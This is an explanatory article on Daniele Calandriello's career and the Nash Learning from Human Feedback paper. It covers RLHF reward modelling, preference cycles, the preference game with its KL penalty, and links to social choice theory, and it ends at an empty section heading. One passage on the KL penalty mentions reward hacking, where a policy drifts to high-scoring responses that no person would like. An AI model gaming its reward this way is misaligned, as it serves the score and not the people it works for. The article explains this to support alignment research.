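# Daniele Calandriello and Nash Learning from Human Feedback

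## The paper, Calandriello's part in it, and the training method it set out to change

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for fine-tuning large language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* as an alternative to the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF reduces the judgements to a score for each single response, while NLHF fits a preference model, which takes two responses to the same prompt and gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Those probabilities are the payoffs of a two-player game, and training moves the language model toward the game's Nash equilibrium, a way of responding that no other beats more than half the time.

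Daniele Calandriello, a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of nine authors who share equal credit for "Nash Learning from Human Feedback". The paper's method keeps much of the standard one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), including its data and its way of keeping a model close to where it started.

### How RLHF trains a language model

Researchers in this field treat a language model as a *policy*, π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. RLHF starts from a model already trained on a large body of text and then on example responses (supervised fine-tuning). This starting model is called the reference policy, μ, and it stays in use throughout RLHF.

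RLHF uses comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, without having to grade either. For example, Munos and colleagues, who ran the whole RLHF pipeline as a baseline for their own method, used Reddit posts as prompts and short summaries of those posts as responses. Their training set held 92,820 examples, each consisting of a post, the summary the human rater preferred and the summary the rater rejected.

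The next step turns the comparisons into a reward model, which takes one response to a prompt and returns a single number, r(x, y). Since the data contain no numbers, something has to connect scores to choices, and the usual connection is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers y to y′. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and returns 1/2 when the two scores are equal. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. A player's rating means little alone, but the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

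If one response scores log 9 (about 2.2) and another scores 0, the gap is log 9 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−log 9)) = 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 9/10, so nine people in ten should prefer the first response. A third response with a score of log 2 (about 0.7) should beat the 0 response two times in three and lose to the log 9 response nine times in eleven. A quicker method is to raise e to the power of each score, which gives the three responses weights of 9, 1 and 2 respectively. The chance that a response wins a comparison is its own weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores.

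Fitting the reward model means choosing scores under which the recorded choices look probable. For each comparison the training procedure computes a loss,

−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)),

and adjusts the model to bring the average loss down. If the model gives the preferred response log 9 and the rejected one 0, it had put 90% on what the rater in fact chose, and the loss is about 0.11. Had the rater chosen the other response, the loss would be about 2.30. The size of the correction follows the size of the surprise: the push on the gap between the two scores is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the outcome that did not occur, 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Over many thousands of comparisons the scores settle where the predicted win rates fit the observed ones as well as one number per response allows.

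A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a score. Munos and colleagues used one with 3 billion parameters, gave it a post and one summary, and took a single raw output value as the score.

With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning takes over. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward responses that score well. The quantity to maximise is

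average reward − τ · KL(π, μ)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) over the responses the policy generates. It is zero when the policy and the reference agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference would rarely produce. The number τ sets the weight of the penalty. For their baseline, Munos and colleagues tried five values of τ between 0.01 and 0.2, settled on 0.05, and ran 10,000 updates.

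For a small case, the best policy under this objective can be calculated exactly by multiplying each response's reference probability by e^(r/τ) and rescaling the results to sum to one. If the reference policy is equally likely to give any of the three responses above, their new probabilities with τ = 1 are 1/12, 1/6 and 3/4. With τ = 0.5, the response scoring log 9 has a probability of 94%. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring response approaches one, however small its lead.

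The penalty exists because a model of human judgement is reliable only near the data it was trained on. Far from that data, a policy can produce responses that score highly but that no person would like, a failure known as reward hacking. Munos and colleagues keep the penalty in NLHF for this reason, and also for cases where the trained model must stay close to a policy already known to be safe.

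NLHF keeps the comparisons and the reference policy but replaces the reward model with a preference model, so it no longer relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which cannot represent every pattern of human preference. In the last stage, NLHF compares the policy's response with one from an opponent policy. The reward is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response, rather than a fixed score. Because what counts as a good response depends on the opponent, the authors need a concept from game theory to define the goal of training.

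### Calandriello's career and his part in the paper

Calandriello came to this subject from a different area of machine learning. He did his master's work on safety and efficiency in reinforcement learning with Marcello Restelli at the Politecnico di Milano. He received his doctorate in 2017 from the Lille centre of INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, where Michal Valko and Alessandro Lazaric supervised him. There he worked on scalable sequential learning, the study of algorithms that learn from data arriving step by step and must remain practical to run as the data grow.

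His thesis, *Efficient Sequential Learning in Structured and Constrained Environments*, addresses a bottleneck in a flexible family of statistical models. Fitting such a model starts with computing the similarity between every pair of samples, so the time and memory required grow with the square of the number of samples. A million samples would need a table with a trillion entries. Often a dataset has far less independent structure than its size suggests, and a small "dictionary" of well-chosen samples can represent the whole. Choosing those samples uniformly at random almost always loses useful information, so the choice has to adapt to the data.

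He then held a postdoctoral position in Lorenzo Rosasco's laboratory before becoming a research scientist at DeepMind in Paris. From 2018 on he worked on applying these randomised techniques to reinforcement learning and to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its pick. The NLHF paper also uses a bandit setting, with the prompt as the context and the response as the option picked. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the NLHF paper, still lists him at Google DeepMind. It lists Valko, his former doctoral supervisor and a co-author of both papers, at Isara Labs.

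The conference version of the NLHF paper has eighteen authors, seventeen of them listed under Google DeepMind and one, Côme Fiegel, under the French graduate school ENSAE Paris. Calandriello is listed third, after Rémi Munos and Valko. He is one of nine authors marked as equal contributors and one of four corresponding authors, along with Munos, Valko and Bilal Piot. The paper has no statement of who did what, so there is no basis for crediting the game, the proof or the experiments to him or any other single author.

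### From preprint to conference paper

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* first appeared as a preprint on 1 December 2023 with seventeen authors, and the last revision, in June 2024, had eighteen. They presented the paper that summer in Vienna at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. It is on pages 36743 to 36768 of volume 235 of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research.

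In the abstract on the conference's poster page, Munos and colleagues write that reward models cannot "fully represent the richness of human preferences" and depend on the distribution of their training data. The abstract in the proceedings omits that sentence, although they argue both points at length in the paper. The conference version also covers work released in 2024, after the first preprint, including a paper with Calandriello as first author that connects NLHF to an earlier method from the same group.

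### Precursors

Learning from comparisons is older than RLHF. Munos and colleagues' review of prior work goes back to 2011, when Riad Akrour and co-workers learned a model of preferences over whole histories of behaviour and Weiwei Cheng and co-workers trained a model to rank an agent's possible actions. The standard form of RLHF, with a learned reward model as an intermediate step, dates from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it widely known.

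The game at the centre of NLHF also has a precedent. Tiapkin and colleagues, including NLHF co-authors Calandriello and Valko, trace the formulation to a 2015 paper by Miroslav Dudík and colleagues on *dueling bandits*. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which of them won. One natural goal is to find the option that beats every other option head to head, which voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Such an option does not always exist. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, each option loses to another. Dudík and colleagues therefore looked for a lottery over options that wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent, and called it a *von Neumann winner*. One always exists, and it is the same as the Nash equilibrium of the preference game. The NLHF paper mentions dueling bandits as a well-studied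 problem but does not cite Dudík and colleagues.

In a 2023 paper, Yuanhao Wang, Qinghua Liu and Chi Jin asked whether RLHF is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. As Munos and colleagues describe it, that paper already considers how to learn Nash equilibria of a human preference model. It reduces the task to finding equilibria, within a restricted set of policies, in a special class of two-player Markov games (games that unfold over a sequence of states).

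The third precursor was Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), also published in 2023, by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and six colleagues, including Calandriello. All seven are among the nine equal contributors to NLHF. IPO does without the reward model and trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, to raise the probability that people prefer its responses to those of an opponent that never changes. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), a better-known method from the same year, also skips the separate reward model, but its loss is derived from the Bradley-Terry formula. With IPO, the group had already made the probability of winning a comparison its objective, but had yet to let the opponent improve as well.

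The first contribution that Munos and colleagues list, framing the task as the search for the Nash equilibrium of a general preference model, has precedents. Dudík and colleagues had described the solution concept eight years earlier, and Wang, Liu and Jin had applied it to human feedback. The name "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" is new, and Tiapkin and colleagues use it for the whole line of research. A more substantial addition is the KL penalty inside the game, which penalizes each player for straying from the reference policy, as in RLHF. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium. They also contribute an algorithm, Nash-MD, with a proof that it converges to that equilibrium when the policy is a simple table of probabilities, and an approximate version for neural networks. Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the reference policy, whereas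 older methods for solving such games often need the average of all the policies from training, which for a language model would mean storing and sampling from many copies of a very large network.

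## Why the paper replaces a reward score with pairwise preferences

The best-known argument for a preference model is that people's preferences can form cycles, which no reward model can represent. Munos and colleagues also make two arguments that do not depend on cycles. First, if the Bradley-Terry formula is even slightly wrong, the fitted scores depend on which responses the raters happened to see. Second, the policy with the highest average score can lose to another policy more than half the time, even if the formula is exactly right.

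### Why a score cannot represent a cycle

Suppose most people prefer response A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. A reward model that reproduced all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the model would still assign each response a single number.

Bradley-Terry also rules out many preferences that contain no cycle, so showing that cycles are rare would not be enough to show that it is right. Under the formula, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B nine times in ten and B beats C nine times in ten, the odds of A beating C must be 81 to 1, or about 99 times in 100. If A beats C only 95 times in 100, the formula gets the probabilities wrong even though the preferences still give a clear order of A, B, C.

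Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that wrong probabilities often do no harm. To pick the best response, a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. But they assume that each response has a fixed true utility and that annotators differ only by a random bias added to it. If a population's preferences cycle, no such utility exists, so their argument answers the 81-to-1 problem but not the objection about cycles.

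### Whether human preferences cycle

A cycle can appear in a population even if every person in it is consistent. Munos and colleagues show this with three people who rank three responses:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | y3 | y1 | y2 |
| Person 2 | y2 | y3 | y1 |
| Person 3 | y1 | y2 | y3 |

Three people compare three responses, y1, y2 and y3. Persons 1 and 3 prefer y1 to y2, persons 2 and 3 prefer y2 to y3, and persons 1 and 2 prefer y3 to y1. A person picked at random therefore prefers y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1, each with probability 2/3. Voting theorists call this cycle the Condorcet paradox. A reward model trained on each pair equally often can do no better than give all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance for each response in every pair.

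The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of example to argue that Bradley-Terry wastes data. Making the formula valid would require keeping one person's judgements and discarding the rest, while a general preference model can use everyone's.

The example shows that cycles are possible, but not that they matter for training. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that preferences with no Condorcet winner must contain a cycle, but preferences with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner. For example, three mediocre responses can beat one another in a cycle while a fourth beats all of them, so the cycle doesn't affect which response is best.

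Munos and colleagues note only that researchers have long debated whether a single person's preferences can cycle. The classic evidence is Amos Tversky's 1969 paper "Intransitivity of Preferences". Tversky offered people a series of gambles in which each slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. People tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the difference in chances was hard to see. They tended to choose the safer gamble when comparing the two ends of the series, where the difference was obvious, so their preferences formed a cycle. Tversky had selected these participants because they already leaned this way in a preliminary session.

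In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober disputed this reading. They reconsidered Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found much of it consistent with people whose rankings are transitive at every moment but vary from one trial to the next. This is like the three-person example, with one person on three occasions in place of three people. The finding weakens the evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences, but does little to solve the problem for a reward model, which has to fit the pooled choices whatever produced them.

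Later papers on NLHF tend to rely on a 1954 experiment by Kenneth May. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites it alongside Tversky, and *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites it alone as evidence of cycles in a population's preferences. May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The majority choices formed a cycle, and so did the individual choices of 17 of the students. May designed the options to trade these three attributes off against one another, which may not be true of two summaries of a Reddit post.

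### How common cycles are in current data

The data people collect for RLHF are badly suited to detecting cycles in preferences. Detecting a cycle among three responses to the same prompt requires all three pairwise comparisons, but in typical reward-modelling data, as Sun and colleagues describe them, each response appears in only one comparison.

Even very large datasets may not reveal cycles in human preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Nearly all of them come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange threads, which counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has the higher vote score. These labels follow the order of the vote scores, so they cannot form a cycle, even if the voters would have produced one by comparing each pair directly.

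Measurements are much easier to find for language models that act as judges. These measurements also matter for NLHF, because developers often use such judges in place of human raters. A judge that flipped a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, which gives a baseline for comparison.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares two answers to the same instruction. For sets of three models, they had a judge compare the answers in both orders to reduce its bias toward one position, then counted the instructions on which its preferences were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on about 4% of instructions when one of the three models was much weaker than the others, and on 8.5% when all three were of similar quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate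 was between 21% and 23% throughout, not far from what coin flipping would give. Xu and colleagues suspect that this weaker judge could not tell the answers apart and fell back on its biases.

Jahan and colleagues tested somewhat newer judges on long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. They did not give a rate for the human labels. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the choices of 20 models on Quora data and found that more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Position bias accounts for some of this correlation. Without the six models that most favoured one position, it weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

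Many of the judges' cycles seem to be mistakes, since they are most frequent in weak judges and, with GPT-4-Turbo, among answers of nearly equal quality. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions, they found no cycle among 20 models. They then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to a tournament in which every model met every other. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 96.4% with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, compared with 95.0% for the usual method of comparing each model with one fixed baseline. A single score can therefore work well for ranking whole models, but a reward model has the harder job of scoring individual responses to a given prompt, where the inconsistencies did appear.

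None of this shows how often people's preferences cycle. A judge's cycles are errors in one system's choices, whereas the cycle in the three-person example comes from real differences of taste.

### Reward scores depend on which responses people compared

The second argument needs only that Bradley-Terry be wrong somewhere. Let π be the policy that generated the responses for comparison, and suppose there is unlimited data from it. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores then satisfy, for every response y that π can produce,

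P(y ≻ π) = P_BT(y ≻ π)

The left side is how often people prefer y to a random response from π, and the right side is how often the scores predict they will. So the scores match each response's average win rate, but they can be wrong about individual pairs, and the average depends on which responses π tends to produce.

The three-person cycle shows the effect. If π produces the three responses equally often, each wins half the time on average and all three get the same score. If π instead produces y2 half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, y1's average win rate rises to 54% because it beats y2, while y2 stays at 50% and y3 drops to 46%. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.17 for y1, 0 for y2 and −0.17 for y3. A policy trained on this reward would favour y1, and the model would predict that 58% of people prefer y1 to y3, when only a third do. With the same three people,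 the top score would go to y2 if π produced more of y3, and to y3 if π produced more of y1.

Munos and colleagues prove in general that if the fitted scores mispredict any pair, some other policy that can produce the same responses would lead to different gaps between the scores. To prove this, they use a policy that produces one response in the mispredicted pair more often. With the old scores, the other response's predicted average win rate would now be wrong. The first result rules this out, so the scores must change. If Bradley-Terry holds exactly, no pair is mispredicted and the gaps don't depend on the policy in this way.

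Unlike a reward model's, a preference model's ideal output doesn't depend on how often a pair of responses came up in training. It is the share of people who prefer the first response to the second. Munos and colleagues see this as an advantage when developers train in rounds, collecting new comparisons from each updated policy. They argue that developers would have to completely relearn a reward model each time, but could keep the same preference model and add the new data.

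Calandriello and his coauthors also concede that the advantage is only partial in practice. With finite data or an imperfect model, a preference model will also be more accurate on the kinds of responses it has seen more often. They expect it to depend on the data "significantly less" than a reward model does, but their experiments do not test this by varying the source of the comparisons.

### The highest average reward can lose

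In the last argument, the Bradley-Terry model is assumed to hold exactly. The three scores are the same as in the RLHF example above: 0 for y1, log 9 for y2 and log 2 for y3. If any policy is allowed, the best one always answers y2, which has the highest score and is preferred to both of the others.

Suppose, though, that the policy must give y1 exactly twice the probability of y2. One option is the mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0), which answers y1 two times in three and y2 otherwise. Another is to answer y3 every time. Their average rewards are

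- mixture: (2/3) · 0 + (1/3) · log 9 ≈ 0.73
- y3 alone: log 2 ≈ 0.69

so RLHF would choose the mixture. But y3 beats y1 with probability 2/3 and beats y2 with probability 2/11, which gives it a win rate against the mixture of

(2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 50/99,

slightly more than half. The mixture gets its high average from y2's large score, which it collects a third of the time. A win rate gives less credit for a large score, because no response can win more than 100% of its comparisons.

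This also limits the defence by Sun and colleagues. An increasing transformation of the reward preserves the order of individual responses, but it can change the order of averages. Replacing each score here with the response's chance of beating y1 gives 1/2, 9/10 and 2/3. The responses stay in the same order, but the mixture now averages 0.63, below y3's 0.67. The order is enough for picking the best of several finished responses, but RLHF maximises an average under a penalty, so the spacing of the scores also matters.

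Munos and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can softly impose this constraint, in answer to the objection that nobody would impose one so odd. If the reference policy gives y1 twice the probability of y2 and the penalty on changing that ratio is strong, the trained policy will stay close to it. The conflict can therefore occur in ordinary training, but the example doesn't show how often it does, and a win rate of 50.5% is a very small margin.

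A related example in the paper uses the numbers 1 to 9 as responses, and everyone agrees that larger is better. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and another from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Preferences between policies can therefore form a cycle even when everyone ranks the responses in the same order. A policy free to answer 9 every time would beat all three.

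### Tests of reward models against preference models

Munos and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on the Reddit summaries. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size on the same comparisons, then checked how often each picked the summary the human rater preferred. The test set contained only high-confidence judgements. At its best, the preference model agreed with the rater about 78% of the time, and the reward model about 76%.

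This is very little evidence about cycles. The test scores one pair at a time, so it cannot show whether the pairs form a cycle, and judgements that raters are confident about are probably the least likely to contain one. Reading both summaries side by side may also make it easier for a model to detect the difference between them. Even if the data had consisted entirely of three-person cycles, a perfect preference model would have matched 67% of individual choices and the best strict ranking 56%, so a small gap in accuracy is hard to interpret either way.

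Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. They compared a Bradley-Terry model with a general preference model that can represent cycles, and with a hybrid that adds a cyclic term to an ordinary difference in scores. On RewardBench 2, where a model mostly has to pick the best of four responses, the versions built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.10%, 70.08% and 70.95%. On the smaller Gemma-2B, the best version of each scored 55.93%, 56.40% and 57.63%. The general model gained almost nothing over Bradley-Terry from being able to represent cycles, and the hybrid gained about one or two points. However, RewardBench 2 doesn't penalize a reward model for being unable to represent cycles, because a task with a known best answer never requires one. Huang and colleagues also tested the models directly by building cycles into synthetic data, and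 the hybrid learned them. This shows that the hybrid works as intended, but not how many cycles real data contain.

The difference is larger in the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained. They ran their own game-based algorithm on a model derived from Llama-3-8B, once with preferences from a Bradley-Terry reward model and once with preferences from a preference model. The preference model raised the win rate from 37.6% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 34.7% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. They also tried both models with an iterated form of DPO, whose loss assumes Bradley-Terry and so cannot represent cyclic preferences. There the preference model raised the win rate only from 28.3% to 28.5% on AlpacaEval, but from 24.2% to 29.6% on Arena-Hard. At least the Arena-Hard gain under DPO therefore probably comes from more accurate labels rather than from cycles.

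Some developers accept that cycles exist but still use Bradley-Terry. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences are "often intransitive and context-dependent", and treats the formula as a smooth approximation to them. Its data pipeline looks for inconsistent regions, including cycles, and corrects or down-weights annotations that conflict with human-verified examples. The reported agreement with human judgement is 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. This approach is sensible when cycles come from careless labelling, but when they come from groups of people who want different things, it removes some of their preferences from the data.

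## The Nash equilibrium as the goal of training

There may be no response that beats all the others, so Munos and colleagues look for the best policy instead. They define "best" through a game between two policies.

### The preference game

Each player chooses a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person picks the better answer. The first player, with policy π, receives P(π ≻ π′), the probability that the person prefers its answer, averaged over prompts and over the responses the two policies might give. The second player, with policy π′, receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The goal of training is

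π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

For any policy π, the inner minimum is its win rate against the policy that does best against it. The policy π* maximizes this worst-case win rate.

That worst-case win rate is exactly one half. It cannot be higher, because a rival can copy any policy and win half the time. If the first player could choose after seeing the rival's policy, it could win at least half the time by copying that policy. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the order of choosing makes no difference in a game like this as long as both players can randomise. So π* wins at least half the time against any rival. If both players use π*, neither gains by changing policy alone, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

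Randomising is essential. In the three-person cycle of the previous section, each response loses to one of the others two times in three, but a policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any policy.

Unlike a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy gives that response every time, since a policy that sometimes answered differently would lose to the Condorcet winner more often than not.

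The equilibrium also differs from the best response to a fixed opponent. In the same cycle, the best policy against an opponent that always answers y2 is to answer y1, which beats y2 two times in three but loses to y3 just as often. IPO trains against a fixed opponent, so it gives no guarantee about how the policy will do against others.

### An example with three types of people

Munos and colleagues compare the equilibrium with the RLHF solution in a population of three types. Each type has one firm preference and is evenly split on the other two pairs. Type 1 has a share of 1/3 − ε, and the other two types have 1/3 + ε/2 each. With ε = 0.06, the population is:

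| | Share | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 27.3% | y2 over y1 |
| Type 2 | 36.3% | y1 over y3 |
| Type 3 | 36.3% | y3 over y2 |

In the whole population, y2 beats y1 with probability 0.637, while y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2 with probability 0.682 each. If raters compare every pair equally often, y1 has the highest average win rate at about 52%, followed by y3 at 50% and y2 at about 48%. Bradley-Terry scores follow the same order, so a policy trained by RLHF without a KL penalty always answers y1.

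The equilibrium policy answers y1 and y2 with probability 0.363 each and y3 with probability 0.273. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the policy gives y3 least often because y2's lead over y1 is the narrowest of the three. Against this mixture, always answering y1 wins with probability 0.363 · 0.5 + 0.363 · 0.363 + 0.273 · 0.682 = 0.5, as does always answering y2 or always answering y3.

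If ε is instead −0.06, type 1 is the largest group at 39.3%, and the other two have 30.3% each. The average win rates of y1 and y2 swap, and RLHF switches from always choosing y1 to always choosing y2. The equilibrium probabilities move only to 0.303, 0.303 and 0.393. RLHF would make the same switch if ε went from 0.001 to −0.001, which would barely affect the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues count this smoothness as an advantage of NLHF.

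The contrast is weaker in practice because RLHF normally includes the KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.05, the value used in the paper's RLHF baseline, RLHF would answer y1 about 72% of the time at ε = 0.06. Its probabilities would also change smoothly as ε passed through zero.

Without a penalty, a small change in preferences can also reverse the equilibrium policy, which always answers A if 51% of people prefer A to B but always answers B if only 49% do. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call this "fragile consensus" in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. A preference model is an estimate, and an error smaller than its statistical noise can reverse a narrow majority. To guard against this, the researchers let the opponent choose both a rival policy and the least favourable preference probabilities within some distance of the estimates.

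### Whether the mixture serves diverse preferences

In the example given by Munos and colleagues, the near-uniform equilibrium mixture pleases fewer people and displeases more than a policy that always answers y1. If the policy always answers y1, 36.3% of people (type 2) get the response they firmly prefer, and 27.3% (type 1) get the one they firmly reject. Under the mixture, a random person has a 33.1% chance of getting the preferred response and the same chance of getting the rejected one. Munos and colleagues believe that the mixture is "more aligned with the diversity of human preferences" than the y1 policy. It does spread the disappointment across types, whereas always answering y1 would disappoint only type 1.

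The probabilities also don't match the sizes of the groups. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) work out the general case of three groups with cyclic rankings in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose 45% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. By their formula, the equilibrium response is A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, so the smallest group's favourite appears four times as often as the middle group's.

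When preferences don't form a cycle, the equilibrium may not be diverse. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the policy always gives that response, and the other 49% never get one they would have chosen. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study what happens when a model offers several responses and the user keeps the best. They prove that the equilibrium policy is optimal for a single response, but that for some populations no number of additional samples from it can guarantee a win rate noticeably above one half, because the samples are all the same. Other policies can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1) with k samples, or 75% with three. Cai and Zheng derive these policies from a game with k + 1 players, in which each player gives one response that has to beat the responses of all the others.

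The diversity claim therefore holds in a narrow sense. The equilibrium randomises among responses when no single one has majority support against every other, but it does not represent minorities in proportion to their numbers.

### The game with a KL penalty

Munos and colleagues do not actually train toward the equilibrium described so far. As in RLHF, they add a KL penalty, here one for each player:

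P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ)

This regularised game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, while the original game can have several. For instance, if people are evenly split between two responses, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. With the penalty, each opponent has only one best response, because the KL divergence is strictly convex. There cannot be two different equilibrium policies, because both would have to be best responses to the same opponent.

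The equilibrium policy satisfies

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

This is the RLHF solution with the win rate against π* in place of the reward. Since π* appears on both sides, the formula does not give π* directly, and finding it requires an algorithm such as Nash-MD.

The penalty weakens the guarantee. The regularised game is still symmetric, so P_τ(π* ≻ π′) is at least one half for every rival π′. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

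P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ · KL(π*, μ) − τ · KL(π′, μ)

A rival no further from μ than π* therefore wins at most half the time, but one further away may win more.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the reference policy answers A 10% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium π* answers A 23% of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, π* wins 42% of comparisons, and the inequality guarantees it at least 28%. Without the penalty, the equilibrium would always answer A, which is the Condorcet winner. The paper's abstract describes a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any competitor. This is true only of the game without the penalty, but the paper proves convergence for the game with the penalty.

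A result in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) is a good reason to accept the weaker guarantee. The paper studies how close a method can get to the true equilibrium when it samples from a reference policy and has only an imperfect preference model. It measures the shortfall by the duality gap, the difference between the highest win rate any rival achieves against a policy and the policy's own lowest win rate. In the worst case, for any algorithm, this gap grows with the preference model's error multiplied by a measure of how rarely the reference policy produces some responses. The guarantee of one half against every rival is therefore out of reach when it depends on responses the reference policy rarely produces, which are the responses the penalty discourages.

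### Maximal lotteries and majority rule

Social choice theory studies rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, use it to assess NLHF. A maximal lottery is a voting rule from the 1960s that chooses a random mixture of options such that voters, on average, prefer no other mixture. The paper proves that the NLHF objective produces this mixture, which is also the von Neumann winner of Dudík and colleagues. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of people's preferences, a policy that can be any distribution over responses, no KL penalty, and random choices by people who are indifferent. Under these conditions the result favours NLHF, because maximal lotteries always select a Condorcet winner if one exists.

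RLHF does not always favour the option that a majority prefers. Suppose two people rank three colours red, green, blue and three people rank them blue, red, green. A majority ranks blue first. But across all pairwise comparisons red wins seven votes, blue six and green two, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on every pair equally often gives red the highest score. If green is removed, blue gets the highest score.

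Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons of the three colours. The model trained with RLHF answered red almost every time, while the one trained with SPO, a self-play method related to NLHF, answered blue. When the preferences were cyclic, the SPO model gave each colour about a third of the time and the RLHF model settled on one. The experiment uses a single prompt with three one-word answers, so it illustrates the theorem but does not show how often such conflicts arise in real training.

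*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. If three good responses form a cycle and each beats a fourth, the Smith set is those three. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers had proved a result that also favours NLHF: it uses only responses from the Smith set, assuming that no two responses are exactly tied and again without a KL penalty.

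Shi and colleagues also show that the payoff does not have to be the preference probability itself. Among payoffs that vary continuously around a probability of one half, the property holds for any where losing to a majority has a lower payoff than a tie, and where the payoffs for probabilities t and 1 − t average to the payoff for a tie. The log-odds of winning would work equally well. The second condition matters in practice because many preference models, including the kind used in NLHF, do not ensure that the two probabilities for a pair add up to one when the responses are swapped.

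Shi and colleagues' other main result is unfavourable to NLHF. *Preference matching* means giving each response a probability proportional to e raised to its Bradley-Terry score, so that a 51–49 split between two responses produces a 51–49 policy. They prove that no game whose payoffs are a fixed smooth function of the pairwise preferences has this policy as its unique equilibrium in every case. A modified form of RLHF can achieve preference matching. However, the theorem does not cover games with a KL penalty. If Bradley-Terry holds, a game with log-odds payoffs, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1 reduces to RLHF, so its regularised equilibrium is the matching policy.

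### Average welfare

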